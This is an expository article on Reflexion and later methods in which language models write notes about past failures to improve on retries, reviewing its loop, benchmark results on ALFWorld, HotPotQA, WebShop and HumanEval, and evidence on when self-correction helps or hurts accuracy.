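# Reflexion and later methods that feed models their past failures: how they work and where the gains come from

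## What it means to learn from past failures without retraining

Reflexion is a technique for getting a language model to do better at a task it has failed, without retraining it. The model attempts the task, something judges the attempt a failure, and the model then writes a few sentences about what went wrong and what to do differently. Software adds those sentences to the model's prompt when it tries again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and many later methods vary it. Some also keep notes on successes, and some carry notes from one task to another.

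The more familiar way to correct a model is to change its weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it responds to a given text. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) calls this training-time correction and lists its practical obstacles. Outsiders cannot feasibly retrain a giant closed model such as GPT-4, and feedback may not exist yet when training happens. The feedback also usually has to take a form that an optimiser can use, such as a numerical score, which rules out a remark like "you never looked in the cupboard". Reflexion and its successors can use such remarks because they leave the weights unchanged.

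### Why two attempts at the same task differ

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The network then computes the next probabilities from the text with that token added, so one unlikely draw early on can change everything after it.

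A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the software is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, from 4:1 to 16:1, so the software picks the more likely token about 94% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces the odds to 2:1, or about 67%. At T = 0, the software always picks the more likely token.

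The best sampling temperature depends on how many tries the model gets. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that one early code-writing model did best at 0.2 with a single try per problem and at 0.8 with a hundred. Higher temperatures make the samples more varied, which helps when only one of a hundred has to be right. The paper also reports that a single sample from a larger model solves three example problems with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, respectively. A model that fails the second problem has a fair chance of solving it on the next try without having learned anything, but another try at the third will almost certainly fail.

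Setting the temperature to 0 does not make attempts identical in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to varying batch sizes. A server processes many users' requests together, so the batch size depends on traffic, and it changes the order in which numbers are added. Because computers add with limited precision, a different order can slightly change the total, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

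Such differences grow when agents take many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for which automated tests check the fix. One agent at temperature 0 solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the issues, with nothing changed between runs. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to pursue different strategies. If one method beats another by three percentage points on a single run each, the difference may therefore be due to luck.

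### The prompt as the only memory

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts to write. Once training ends, a model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this statelessness in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory methods. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the software sends the whole conversation again with every message. So a model with fixed weights can benefit from a past failure only through text in its current prompt. Information stored in files or databases has no effect until it is added to the prompt.

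An agent is a language model running in a loop with an environment, such as a website, a text game or a command line. The model writes an action, and the software carries it out and adds the action and the environment's response to the prompt before the model writes again. The prompt therefore holds a record of what has happened during the attempt. If the next attempt starts from a fresh prompt, that record is lost, except for any part that was saved.

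Because prompt space is limited, Reflexion usually keeps only the latest one to three notes. But keeping notes in the prompt makes their effect easier to study, since deleting a note leaves the model exactly as it was before. An experimenter can run the same model with the note, without it, or with unrelated text in its place, which is far harder to do with a change that retraining has spread across billions of weights.

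### One failure, step by step

Suppose an agent in a simulated house has to water the fern in the study in at most thirty actions. It walks to the study, finds the fern, and opens one drawer after another looking for a watering can until it runs out of actions.

That is one *trial*, a complete attempt at a task from a fresh start to success, failure or a step limit. The *trajectory* is the full record of the trial, including the model's reasoning, its actions and what the environment returned. The *evaluator* is whatever determines whether the trial succeeded. Here it is a simple rule that checks whether the fern is wet, but in other tasks it may be a known correct answer, a set of software tests or another model.

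After the failure, the model reads the trajectory and writes a *reflection*: "I used all my actions on the study drawers. I passed a cupboard in the hall and never opened it. Next time I will look there first." The software resets the house and starts a second trial with this text in the prompt. The agent opens the cupboard, finds the can and waters the fern.

A *lesson* is broader than a reflection. It is any distilled guidance, from a failure or a success, that the system saves for later use, such as "equipment is often in a different room from the job." The system keeps lessons and old trajectories in a *memory store* outside the model's weights. When a new task arrives, such as polishing a lamp in the bedroom, *retrieval* selects stored items, usually by their similarity to the task, and places them in the prompt.

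The reflection seems to have helped the agent water the fern, but the agent might have succeeded without it. The house has only so many places to look, and a new attempt samples different tokens, so the agent could have wandered into the hall by chance. We would therefore sometimes see a sensible note followed by a success even if the note did nothing.

### Lessons for the same task and lessons for new ones

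The system uses the note about the hall cupboard only for the fern task. This is *within-task memory*, where the system applies a lesson only in further trials at the task that produced it. The original Reflexion works this way, and Luo and colleagues count it among the many agent memories that stay tied to specific tasks. Any gains could also come from the extra attempts, since the agent gets a second trial and perhaps a tenth, and researchers commonly count the task as solved if any trial succeeds. The natural comparison is a *memory-free retry*, a new trial at the same task with nothing carried over from earlier failures.

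With *cross-task memory*, the system carries lessons over to tasks the model has not yet attempted. If each new task gets only one trial, extra attempts at it cannot explain a gain. The lessons may instead help by making the agent familiar with its environment. "The watering can is in the hall cupboard" is useful for every gardening task in that house, but the agent could have learned it just as well from a successful trial or a floor plan, so the benefit has little to do with understanding a mistake. Some of the gain may also come from the mere presence of added text. An extra example can show the model what a valid command looks like, and a reminder to check its work may lengthen its reasoning, whatever the rest of the lesson contains.

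Chance also affects cross-task memory because what the store contains by the fiftieth task depends on how the first forty-nine went, and each of those was partly luck. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, reports that two runs of the same agent can have almost the same overall success rate and still disagree on a meaningful fraction of individual tasks. It therefore counts both the tasks an agent solves in at least one of three runs and the tasks it solves in all three, and it warns that a single run gives an especially incomplete picture of methods whose memory changes as they go.

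### A forerunner and a contemporary

Cross-task memory is older than Reflexion. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) paired GPT-3 with a growing table of user corrections. In their example, a user asks for a word similar to "good" and GPT-3 answers "wood", interpreting the question as being about sound. The user explains that "similar to" means similar in meaning, and the software stores the correction with the question. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the software retrieves that correction and adds it to the prompt, and GPT-3 answers "amazed". GPT-3 also states its interpretation of each question, so users can spot a misunderstanding even when they don't know the answer.

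On word questions of this kind, the share that GPT-3 interpreted correctly rose from 37% to 98%. The researchers also tried filling the prompt with the most recent corrections, without selecting for relevance. This reached 80% on the word questions and matched MemPrompt on a second task, unscrambling words (91% against 90%). The recent corrections probably included relevant ones, so this doesn't show that any text would help, but careful selection clearly didn't produce all of the gain. The corrections came from simulated users who knew what the question meant, so the memory supplied information that GPT-3 did not have. Reflexion's task is harder because the model has to write its own correction.

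*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023), which came out shortly after the first version of Reflexion, uses neither user feedback nor lasting memory. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it, for up to four rounds. Earlier drafts and criticisms stay in the prompt during those rounds and are discarded once the answer is final. This worked well where quality is a matter of preference. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies were preferred to its one-shot replies in 74.6% of comparisons. On maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, going from 92.9% to 93.1%. The weak point was the criticism, as ChatGPT found nothing wrong with its own work on 94% of the maths problems. When an outside source could identify the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points.

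Self-Refine also tests whether refinement helps only because it produces more outputs. ChatGPT wrote four independent answers, and human judges still preferred the refined answer to all four. This is decent evidence for tasks that people judge by taste, but weak evidence for tasks with a right answer, where the method showed little improvement.

A second experiment varied the feedback, and the results depended heavily on the task. When GPT-3.5 invented acronyms, it scored 41.6 with no revision, 48.0 when it revised without feedback, 54.0 with generic feedback and 56.4 with specific feedback. So 12.4 of the 14.8 points gained did not require feedback specific to the draft. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment, it failed completely when it revised without feedback, but scored 31.2 with generic feedback and 43.2 with specific feedback.

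### The benchmarks that recur

Five sets of test tasks appear again and again in this literature.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), usually spelled HotPotQA in research on agents, contains about 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. A reader has to learn from one article that this was Andrew Wood and from another that he had sung for Malfunkshun.

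ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text version of a simulated house, and the fern example above imitates it. An agent types commands to find, clean, heat, cool or move objects. Memory researchers mostly use its 134 test tasks set in rooms that do not appear in the training data. These tasks fall into six types, so a lesson about heating one object may help with many others.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 shopping instructions written by crowd workers. The agent buys one item and receives a reward between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the item meets. The reward is lower if the item is the wrong kind of product. For example, if the instruction asks for two attributes and one option under a certain price, an item that misses only one attribute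 gets a reward of 3/4. Only a reward of 1 counts as success.

HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test automatically checks that a program returns the right output for a given input, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets up working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a store's management pages. Its 812 tasks include posting a question on the forum and finding the date of a past purchase. Programs check the outcome, in many cases by inspecting the site's own database, and a language model judges some free-text answers. The tasks come from 241 templates, about 3.3 tasks per template, so an agent that learns from "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one" may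 soon face the same request with other site names filled in. Zhou and colleagues point out that tasks from the same template can still require different actions. Even so, agents on WebArena can sometimes apply a lesson from one task to another that is nearly identical, and a gain there may not carry over to tasks that are really new.

### The question about gains

When a model fails, writes down why, and then succeeds, it might have succeeded without the note, and published results differ on how likely that is. Shinn and colleagues report that on HotPotQA their comparison agents, retrying at temperature 0.7 with no reflections, solved none of the questions they had failed the first time. But one of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its tasks in a single attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five, with nothing carried over between attempts. On tasks like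 those HotPotQA questions, reflections therefore account for most of the successes that follow them, while on tasks like the coding ones, a good part of the improvement would have come from simply trying again.

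## Reflexion step by step, and what it scored

Shinn and colleagues divide the work among three components. The actor, a language model, attempts the task. The evaluator scores the attempt. The self-reflection model, also a language model, reads a failed attempt and writes the reflection. The actor and the self-reflection model are usually the same model with different prompts, and the evaluator is often a few lines of ordinary code.

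The Reflexion paper has two main versions. A preprint from March 2023 covers ALFWorld, HotPotQA and WebShop, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The version that Shinn and colleagues presented at NeurIPS later that year adds programming tasks and GPT-4. The Reflexion scores below therefore show only how much the method added to the models of 2023.

### The loop

Let t be the number of the trial, starting at 0, and let mem be the list of saved reflections, which starts empty.

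1. The actor attempts the task. Its prompt contains the task, usually a few worked examples, and everything in mem. The result is a trajectory τₜ = [a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …], where each a is an action and each o is the environment's response.
2. The evaluator computes a score, rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ), which in most of the experiments is just pass or fail.
3. If the attempt passed, or no trials remain, the loop ends.
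4. The self-reflection model receives τₜ, rₜ and mem, and writes a reflection srₜ.
5. The software appends srₜ to mem. If mem now holds more than Ω reflections, the oldest drops out of the prompt. Ω is usually between 1 and 3.
6. The software resets the environment, adds 1 to t and goes back to step 1.

(In the printed pseudocode, the loop runs while the evaluator has not passed the attempt *or* trials remain. Taken literally, that would continue after a success. In the paper's prose the loop ends at the first success, and the steps above follow the prose.)

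Shinn and colleagues describe this in terms of reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses an action for each situation and learning means adjusting the policy's parameters. They count both the actor model and mem as parameters, but the model's weights stay fixed, so only mem changes. They call this process "verbal reinforcement" and acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee of success and depends on how well the model can evaluate itself.

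Step 4 is the hardest because the evaluator typically returns a single bit for a trajectory of up to thirty actions, and the self-reflection model has to work out which action caused the failure. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Ideally, the model recognises that action aᵢ led to the mistaken actions aᵢ₊₁ and aᵢ₊₂, and writes down what it should have done instead of aᵢ. For ALFWorld, the prompt asks for a concise new plan that mentions specific actions, and tells the model not to summarise the environment. It also includes two examples, each a failed trajectory followed by an ideal reflection.

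Reflexion's memory is a sliding window of the agent's most recent reflections on one task. It holds three reflections for ALFWorld and HotPotQA and one for programming. The ALFWorld code that Shinn and colleagues released copies the last three reflections into the next prompt under numbered headings and keeps older ones only in a log file. An agent working on task 7 never sees what it wrote about task 6. The code does no similarity search because the whole window always goes into the prompt. Shinn and colleagues suggest that future work replace the window with something more elaborate, such as a database that can find related texts.

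### A mug, a desk lamp and two trials

The paper's main illustration is an ALFWorld task, examining a mug with a desk lamp in a room with two desks, six drawers and six shelves. In the first trial, the actor plans to find a mug and then a lamp. It tries two drawers and then goes to desk 1, where the environment lists both a mug and a desk lamp. It takes the mug, then writes that it needs to find a lamp, although there is one on desk 1. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and the environment returns "Nothing happens." It then moves on to desk 2, which has no lamp, writes that it has found one, and tries twice to switch it on. Neither attempt has any effect, and the trial fails.

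In its reflection, the model writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It adds that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it will start there next time. In the second trial, the actor goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds. Shinn and colleagues report in their preprint that the same agent without reflections solved this task on its sixth trial.

The note was useful, but its diagnosis was wrong. In the successful trial, the agent again took the mug before it used the lamp, so the order had not been the problem. The agent had failed because it walked away from the desk where the lamp was. It needed the lamp's location from the note, and a note containing only that would probably have worked as well.

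It is also unclear how much of the note the model worked out for itself. The preprint's appendix includes the worked examples from the reflection prompt. One of them takes place in a room with the same list of furniture, and the task is to look at a bowl under the desk lamp. Its ideal reflection is almost word for word the one about the mug, including the sentence "I noticed that the desklamp was found on desk 1." The model mostly replaced the bowl with the mug. The diagnosis does not fit the worked example, where the agent did find the lamp first. So this case is decent evidence that a reflection can change the next trial, but poor evidence that the model identified its mistake.

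The paper's HotPotQA illustration has a similar problem. The question asks which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* an actor from the television film *Grown-Ups* was best known for. The agent looks up the film and gets a cast list that includes Sam Kelly. It then searches for the sitcom and answers with the role of its lead actor, Gorden Kaye, who is not on that list. The evaluator marks this wrong. In its reflection, the model recommends searching for Gorden Kaye, which it had just done. In the second trial, the agent instead searches for Sam Kelly and gets the right answer. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) later found more false reflections in the run logs that Shinn and colleagues released.

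### ALFWorld: 130 of 134 tasks

For the ALFWorld experiment, Shinn and colleagues ran the actor on GPT-3 with ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes out its reasoning between actions. Because the environment reports only whether the task is complete, they needed a rule for ending failed trials. They ended a trial if the agent had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or if it had taken more than thirty actions. They also tried having a language model make this decision. The comparison agent followed the same rule, but after a failure the software reset the house without asking for a reflection, so the agent retried without any memory of earlier trials.

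With the simple rule, the Reflexion agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 trials. In the preprint, Shinn and colleagues report that the agent solved 63% of the tasks in the first trial, before any reflection. Retrying without memory eventually raised this to 75%, and retrying with reflections raised it to 97%. Of the roughly 50 tasks the agent failed at first, retrying alone solved about 16 and retrying with reflections solved about 46.

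The comparison was somewhat unequal, though. The preprint's rule was to stop each run once a trial solved no additional tasks. The memory-free agent stopped improving between trials 6 and 7, so under that rule it would have had about seven trials to Reflexion's twelve. One trial without a new success is weak evidence that an agent can't solve more tasks, and five more trials might have added several. Closing the gap would have taken about thirty, which seems very unlikely given how slowly the agent was improving by then.

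Shinn and colleagues attribute the improvement to two things. The model can sometimes identify an early mistake in a long trajectory and plan around it. It can also use its notes over several trials to search a room with many containers more thoroughly. Searching more thoroughly doesn't require the model to understand why it failed, since a list of the places it had already checked would work as well.

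They also sorted the failures by type. Most were what the paper calls hallucination, where the agent repeats a useless action because, for example, it has written that it is holding an object it never picked up. Without memory, the agent's hallucination rate levelled off at 22%. Reflexion eliminated nearly all of these failures, and according to the preprint, the four tasks it never solved were all of this type. It also eliminated every failure caused by running out of actions.

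### HotPotQA: retrying with an answer key

Shinn and colleagues tested three kinds of agent on a random sample of 100 HotPotQA questions. A ReAct agent could search Wikipedia. A chain-of-thought agent, which reasons step by step before answering, relied on what the model already knew. Another chain-of-thought agent received the relevant articles in its prompt, to test reasoning separately from search.

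After each trial, the agent was told whether its answer exactly matched the answer key. It retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its score could not fall, and it gave up on a question after three consecutive failures. This is a reasonable way to study whether reflections help, but it overstates how much the method would help a user, who has no answer key.

The final version reports accuracy for three models, without and with Reflexion:

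| Model | Articles supplied | Searching Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 60% → 77% | 30% → 55% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 57% → 71% | 26% → 38% |
| gpt-4 | 68% → 80% | 39% → 51% |

The gains ranged from 12 to 25 questions out of 100. Stronger models did not gain more, and text-davinci-003, the oldest of the three, gained the most.

If, as Shinn and colleagues claim, the comparison agents never solved a question they had first failed, the entire gain comes from whatever the Reflexion agent had in its prompt. In the preprint's version of the experiment, the memory-free ReAct agent failed 66 questions and then failed all six further trials on each, for 396 retries without a success. If each retry had had even a 1% chance of succeeding, the probability of seeing no successes would be 0.99³⁹⁶, or about 2%, so the model's wrong answers must have been extremely stable. That is possible, since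 the preprint describes a baseline agent repeating the same two searches and getting the same responses, but it doesn't seem to be true of HotPotQA in general. When Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment with GPT-4o-mini in *VRL-Bench*, the memory-free agent's score rose from 36% to 50% with retries.

Unlike the memory-free agent, the Reflexion agent is also told that its previous answer was wrong. This can help a lot when a question has few plausible answers. One of the paper's examples asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The agent answers Pete Doherty, and the evaluator marks this wrong. On the next trial, the agent writes that each has been in seven bands, concludes that the answer is therefore Jonny Craig, and is marked correct. The reasoning doesn't support the answer, but Craig was the only name left. The accompanying reflection is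 a paragraph about researching both musicians' past and current bands, and the agent could have reached the right answer without it.

The researchers ran one experiment that partly controls for this. They gave the chain-of-thought agent the articles and compared a version that saw its most recent trajectory, including the answer it gave, with one that went through the reflection step. The reflection step added 8 percentage points over the trajectory alone. This is the paper's best evidence that writing the lesson helps beyond keeping a record of the failure, but the gain is eight questions in a single sample of 100, and the paper doesn't report how much it varies between runs.

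### Programming: tests that the model writes itself

For each programming problem, the model writes its own tests. The software discards any that are not valid code and samples up to six of the rest to serve as the evaluator. If a program fails a test, the self-reflection model explains the failure. The actor then rewrites the function with its previous program, the test results and the latest reflection in the prompt, which is closer to revising than to starting again. When all the tests pass or the attempts run out, the agent submits its program, and the benchmark's hidden tests determine whether it is correct.

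Shinn and colleagues report the results as *pass@1*, the share of problems solved with a single submission, because by their account the hidden tests are run only at the end. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports instead that Reflexion used the hidden tests to trigger repairs. If this is right, the scores benefit from information a programmer would not have, and comparing them with the scores of a single attempt unfairly favors Reflexion.

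The researchers used three benchmarks. HumanEval is the set of 164 Python problems described earlier, and MBPP is a collection of basic Python exercises. LeetcodeHardGym, which the paper introduces, has 40 problems that the practice site Leetcode rates as hard, all released after GPT-4's pretraining cutoff. The researchers also translated some HumanEval and MBPP problems into Rust, whose compiler gives detailed error messages.

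In the table below, the baseline is one attempt by GPT-4. The false-pass rate is the share of incorrect programs among those that passed the agent's own tests, and the false-failure rate is the share of correct programs among those that failed them.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 once | Reflexion | False-pass rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1% | 40% |
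| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |
| LeetcodeHard, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% | not reported | not reported |

The 91% on HumanEval was a record at the time, but it soon became less impressive. Chen, Tao and colleagues measured 87.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with one attempt and no debugging, on a version of HumanEval with more demanding tests. The score on LeetcodeHard doubled because the agent solved six problems instead of three.

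MBPP Python is the one benchmark in the table where Reflexion did worse than the plain model. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to false passes, where a faulty program passes the agent's tests and the agent submits it instead of fixing it. Of the programs that passed the agent's tests, 16.3% were faulty on MBPP Python, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval Python. GPT-4's baseline accuracy was about the same on both, so the difference in test quality seems a natural explanation.

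False passes can explain why Reflexion failed to gain on MBPP Python, but not why it scored below the baseline. If a faulty first program passes the agent's tests, the agent submits it, as the plain model would have, and the score is unchanged. To score lower, the agent has to replace correct programs with incorrect ones, which it can do only after a false failure, when a correct program fails its tests. On MBPP Python, 59% of the programs that failed the agent's tests were correct, the highest rate in the table. The researchers' explanation also fits MBPP Rust poorly, because Reflexion had the same 16% rate of false passes there and still gained 4.5 points. False failures are probably the better explanation, though a three-point difference could also be luck.

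Shinn and colleagues consider false failures less harmful than false passes. After a false failure, the model may identify the test as wrong and leave the program alone, whereas a false pass ends the loop. This is sensible, but it depends on the model attributing the failure to the test rather than the program. Chen, Tao and colleagues found that newer models have trouble with this too. GPT-4o predicted the right output for about 90% of its individual HumanEval tests, but with ten tests per problem, only 59% of its test suites were free of errors. When it revised its programs in response to those tests, its score fell from 87.8% to between 84.1% and 87.2%, depending on the type of feedback and the number of rounds.

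To see which part of the method produced the gain, Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and the reflections separately. They used GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust:

| | No self-written tests | Self-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| **No reflection** | 60% | 60% |
| **Reflection** | 52% | 68% |

Reflection without tests made results worse. The agent could not tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing until the run ended and broke some working programs. Tests without reflection made no difference. According to the researchers, the tests and the compiler caught errors, but the model's fixes did not address them. Results improved only when the agent used both, and the researchers conclude that blind trial-and-error debugging is ineffective on harder tasks.

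The pattern is plausible, but 50 problems are thin evidence for it. The 8-point gain comes from solving 34 problems instead of 30, and the 8-point loss is also a difference of four problems. If we treat the runs as independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of almost ten points from chance alone. The true figure is probably smaller because all four conditions used the same problems, but we can't calculate it because the paper doesn't report which problems each condition solved.

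The experiment's four conditions also don't include the programming equivalent of a memory-free retry, in which the model would write a fresh program each time and submit the first one that passes its tests. In the condition with tests and no reflection, the model still revises its old program. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement on HumanEval, from 80% to 91%, came from making several attempts and filtering them with tests.

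### Where Reflexion gained nothing

On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues ran a ReAct agent with and without reflections on 100 shopping instructions, and stopped after four trials because neither version was improving. The reflections were unhelpful, and the preprint reports that the success rate went from 33% to 34% without them and from 33% to 35% with them, a difference of one purchase.

The researchers suggest that the environment is the cause. In ALFWorld, the environment's responses show the agent which objects and places it can act on, so a failed trial leaves it with useful facts about the room. On WebShop, success depends on finding a search phrase that returns the right product, and the shop's search engine handles ambiguous wording badly. HotPotQA also involves searching, but its Wikipedia queries can be less precise. In the final version, the researchers conclude that Reflexion cannot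 solve tasks that require a lot of diversity and exploration. This fits the mug example. The notes are most useful when the failed trial has already revealed the missing information, such as where the lamp is, and an agent that has never seen the right product has no such information to write down.

Reflexion also did not help starchat-beta, a small, weak open model. Its accuracy on HumanEval Python averaged 26% over eight runs both with and without Reflexion, with a standard deviation under half a percentage point in each case. Shinn and colleagues infer that the ability to self-correct emerges in stronger, larger models. One weak model on one benchmark is limited evidence, and the HotPotQA results show no such trend among the three stronger models, since GPT-4 gained no more than gpt-3.5-turbo did. Both results would make sense if a model must be able to write a usable test and a relevant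 note to benefit, while stronger models above that threshold have fewer failures left to correct.

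## Judging an attempt and writing the lesson

A reflection can go wrong if the evaluator misjudges the attempt or the model misidentifies the cause of the failure. The first error leads to the second when the evaluator rejects a correct answer, because the model will then write an explanation of a mistake it never made.

### What the writer learns from each evaluator

The model writing the reflection learns from an answer key only that the final answer was wrong. On HotPotQA even this can be mistaken, because researchers usually require an exact match, which counts a correct answer in slightly different words as a failure. In a doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) graded 1,000 answers from a 2023 version of ChatGPT by hand and found 80.3% correct, while exact match credited only 50.5%. A Reflexion agent giving those answers would have had to explain a failure on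 roughly three in ten questions even though it had answered them correctly.

A failed unit test is more informative because the writer sees the input, the expected output, and the wrong output or error message. The writer still has to find the faulty line. It also has to trust the test, which is risky when a model wrote it, as in Reflexion's programming experiments.

Hand-written rules fall somewhere in between. The ALFWorld rule ends a trial when the agent keeps repeating an action or takes more than thirty actions. Repetition helps identify an action that isn't working, but reaching the limit gives little sense of what went wrong, since the agent may have made one bad choice early on or worked slowly throughout.

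A model judge can assess almost anything and put its criticism into words, but the criticism may be false. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used three models to judge trick questions that other models had written, and compared the judges' verdicts with those of two graduate students. Agreement was mediocre, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.55, before they discussed their differences, so the task was hard for people too.

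| Evaluator | What the writer learns | What it still has to work out | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer is wrong | Where the reasoning went wrong | Rejecting a correct answer in other words |
| Unit tests | Which input fails, and how | Which line is at fault | A wrong test, or one that misses the bug |
| Hand-written rule | Which limit the agent hit | Why the agent hit it | Stopping an agent that was making progress |
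| Model judge | A written criticism | Whether the criticism is true | Approving a mistake or faulting a correct answer |

### Self-correction with and without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the apparent gains from several 2023 methods for correcting a model's own reasoning depended on the answer key. They used GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions), and the 100 HotPotQA questions from the Reflexion experiments. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, software compared each answer with the key and ended the loop as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

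| Model and questions | First answer | Key ends the loop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

A little algebra explains the pattern. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the chance that the model corrects a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy after a round of self-correction is

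a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c,

which is higher than a only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). With an answer key, s is zero, so accuracy cannot fall. Without one, the bar rises with the quality of the first answers. GPT-4 got 95.5% of its maths problems right the first time, so it would have had to correct wrong answers 21 times as readily as it spoiled right ones. A model that could tell its right answers from its wrong ones would manage that easily, but Huang and colleagues conclude that these models could not.

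Another cause of the collapse on CommonSenseQA is that the wrong options in a multiple-choice question are plausible by design, so a request to review an answer can push the model towards another option. The researchers tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo, including a neutral one that said the answer might be correct or incorrect. Accuracy fell with all three, though by only half a point on each set of questions after two rounds with the mildest wording. With the neutral wording, the accuracy of Llama-2, a weaker open model, fell from 62% to 36.5% on the maths problems.

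Huang and colleagues also questioned some gains that did not depend on an answer key. Self-Refine had raised scores on a constrained writing task from 53.0 to 61.1 using seven model calls, but its feedback prompt spelled out requirements that the first prompt had left vague. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements in the first prompt, one call scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. They also tested whether several copies of a model judge answers better than one. On GSM8K, three copies that criticised one another's answers over two rounds reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over the same number of answers reached 88.2%.

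Some newer models don't seem to gain much from self-review either. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini over up to ten rounds of reflection on three sets of medical questions. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly moved. GPT-4o-mini's went up and down, most of all on one set of exam-style questions, without improving steadily.

### When reflection harms HotPotQA answers

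Asking a model to recheck its answer hints that the answer was wrong. To remove this hint, Yang had ChatGPT answer each question four times independently and critique each answer. The model then received all four answers with their critiques and gave a final answer. In a control condition, it received only the answers.

On HotPotQA, 80.3% of ordinary single answers were correct, as were 80.8% of final answers in the control condition. With critiques, accuracy fell to 76.2%, so the critiques caused the drop. Exact match fell much further, from 50.5% to 37.0%, probably because many revised answers were still correct but no longer used the key's wording. Critiques improved answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Reflection may therefore work better on questions where the model's first answer tends to be a common misconception than on questions where it has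 to combine facts.

Yang then sorted the HotPotQA questions by human-rated difficulty and by how many of the model's first answers were correct. To get enough cases of each kind, Yang added wrong answers that the model had given to slightly altered questions, for a total of ten answers per question. Reflection went from helping to doing harm once the share of correct answers passed about 20% for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones.

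This is roughly what the inequality above predicts, since a model with mostly correct answers has more of them to spoil. It also helps explain why Reflexion did well on the same benchmark, since its agent reflected only on wrong answers. Yang's main results come from a single 2023 model, although the open models Llama-2 and Mixtral behaved similarly. The turning points for a current model could be quite different.

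### Why a failure label does not identify the faulty step

Credit assignment, or finding the faulty step, is hard because a pass-or-fail label carries little information. Picking out one action from thirty takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits. The label supplies at most one bit, and even less when failure was already likely. The model has to get the rest by reading the trajectory and using what it knows about household objects or Wikipedia.

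The environment's response is sometimes enough to identify the mistake. When ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens", the action that produced the message is an obvious candidate. But an action can look fine when the agent takes it and cause problems much later, as when an agent picks the wrong room to search. An attempt can also fail because the agent was too slow, with no single faulty action, or because it made several mistakes, each of which would have caused failure.

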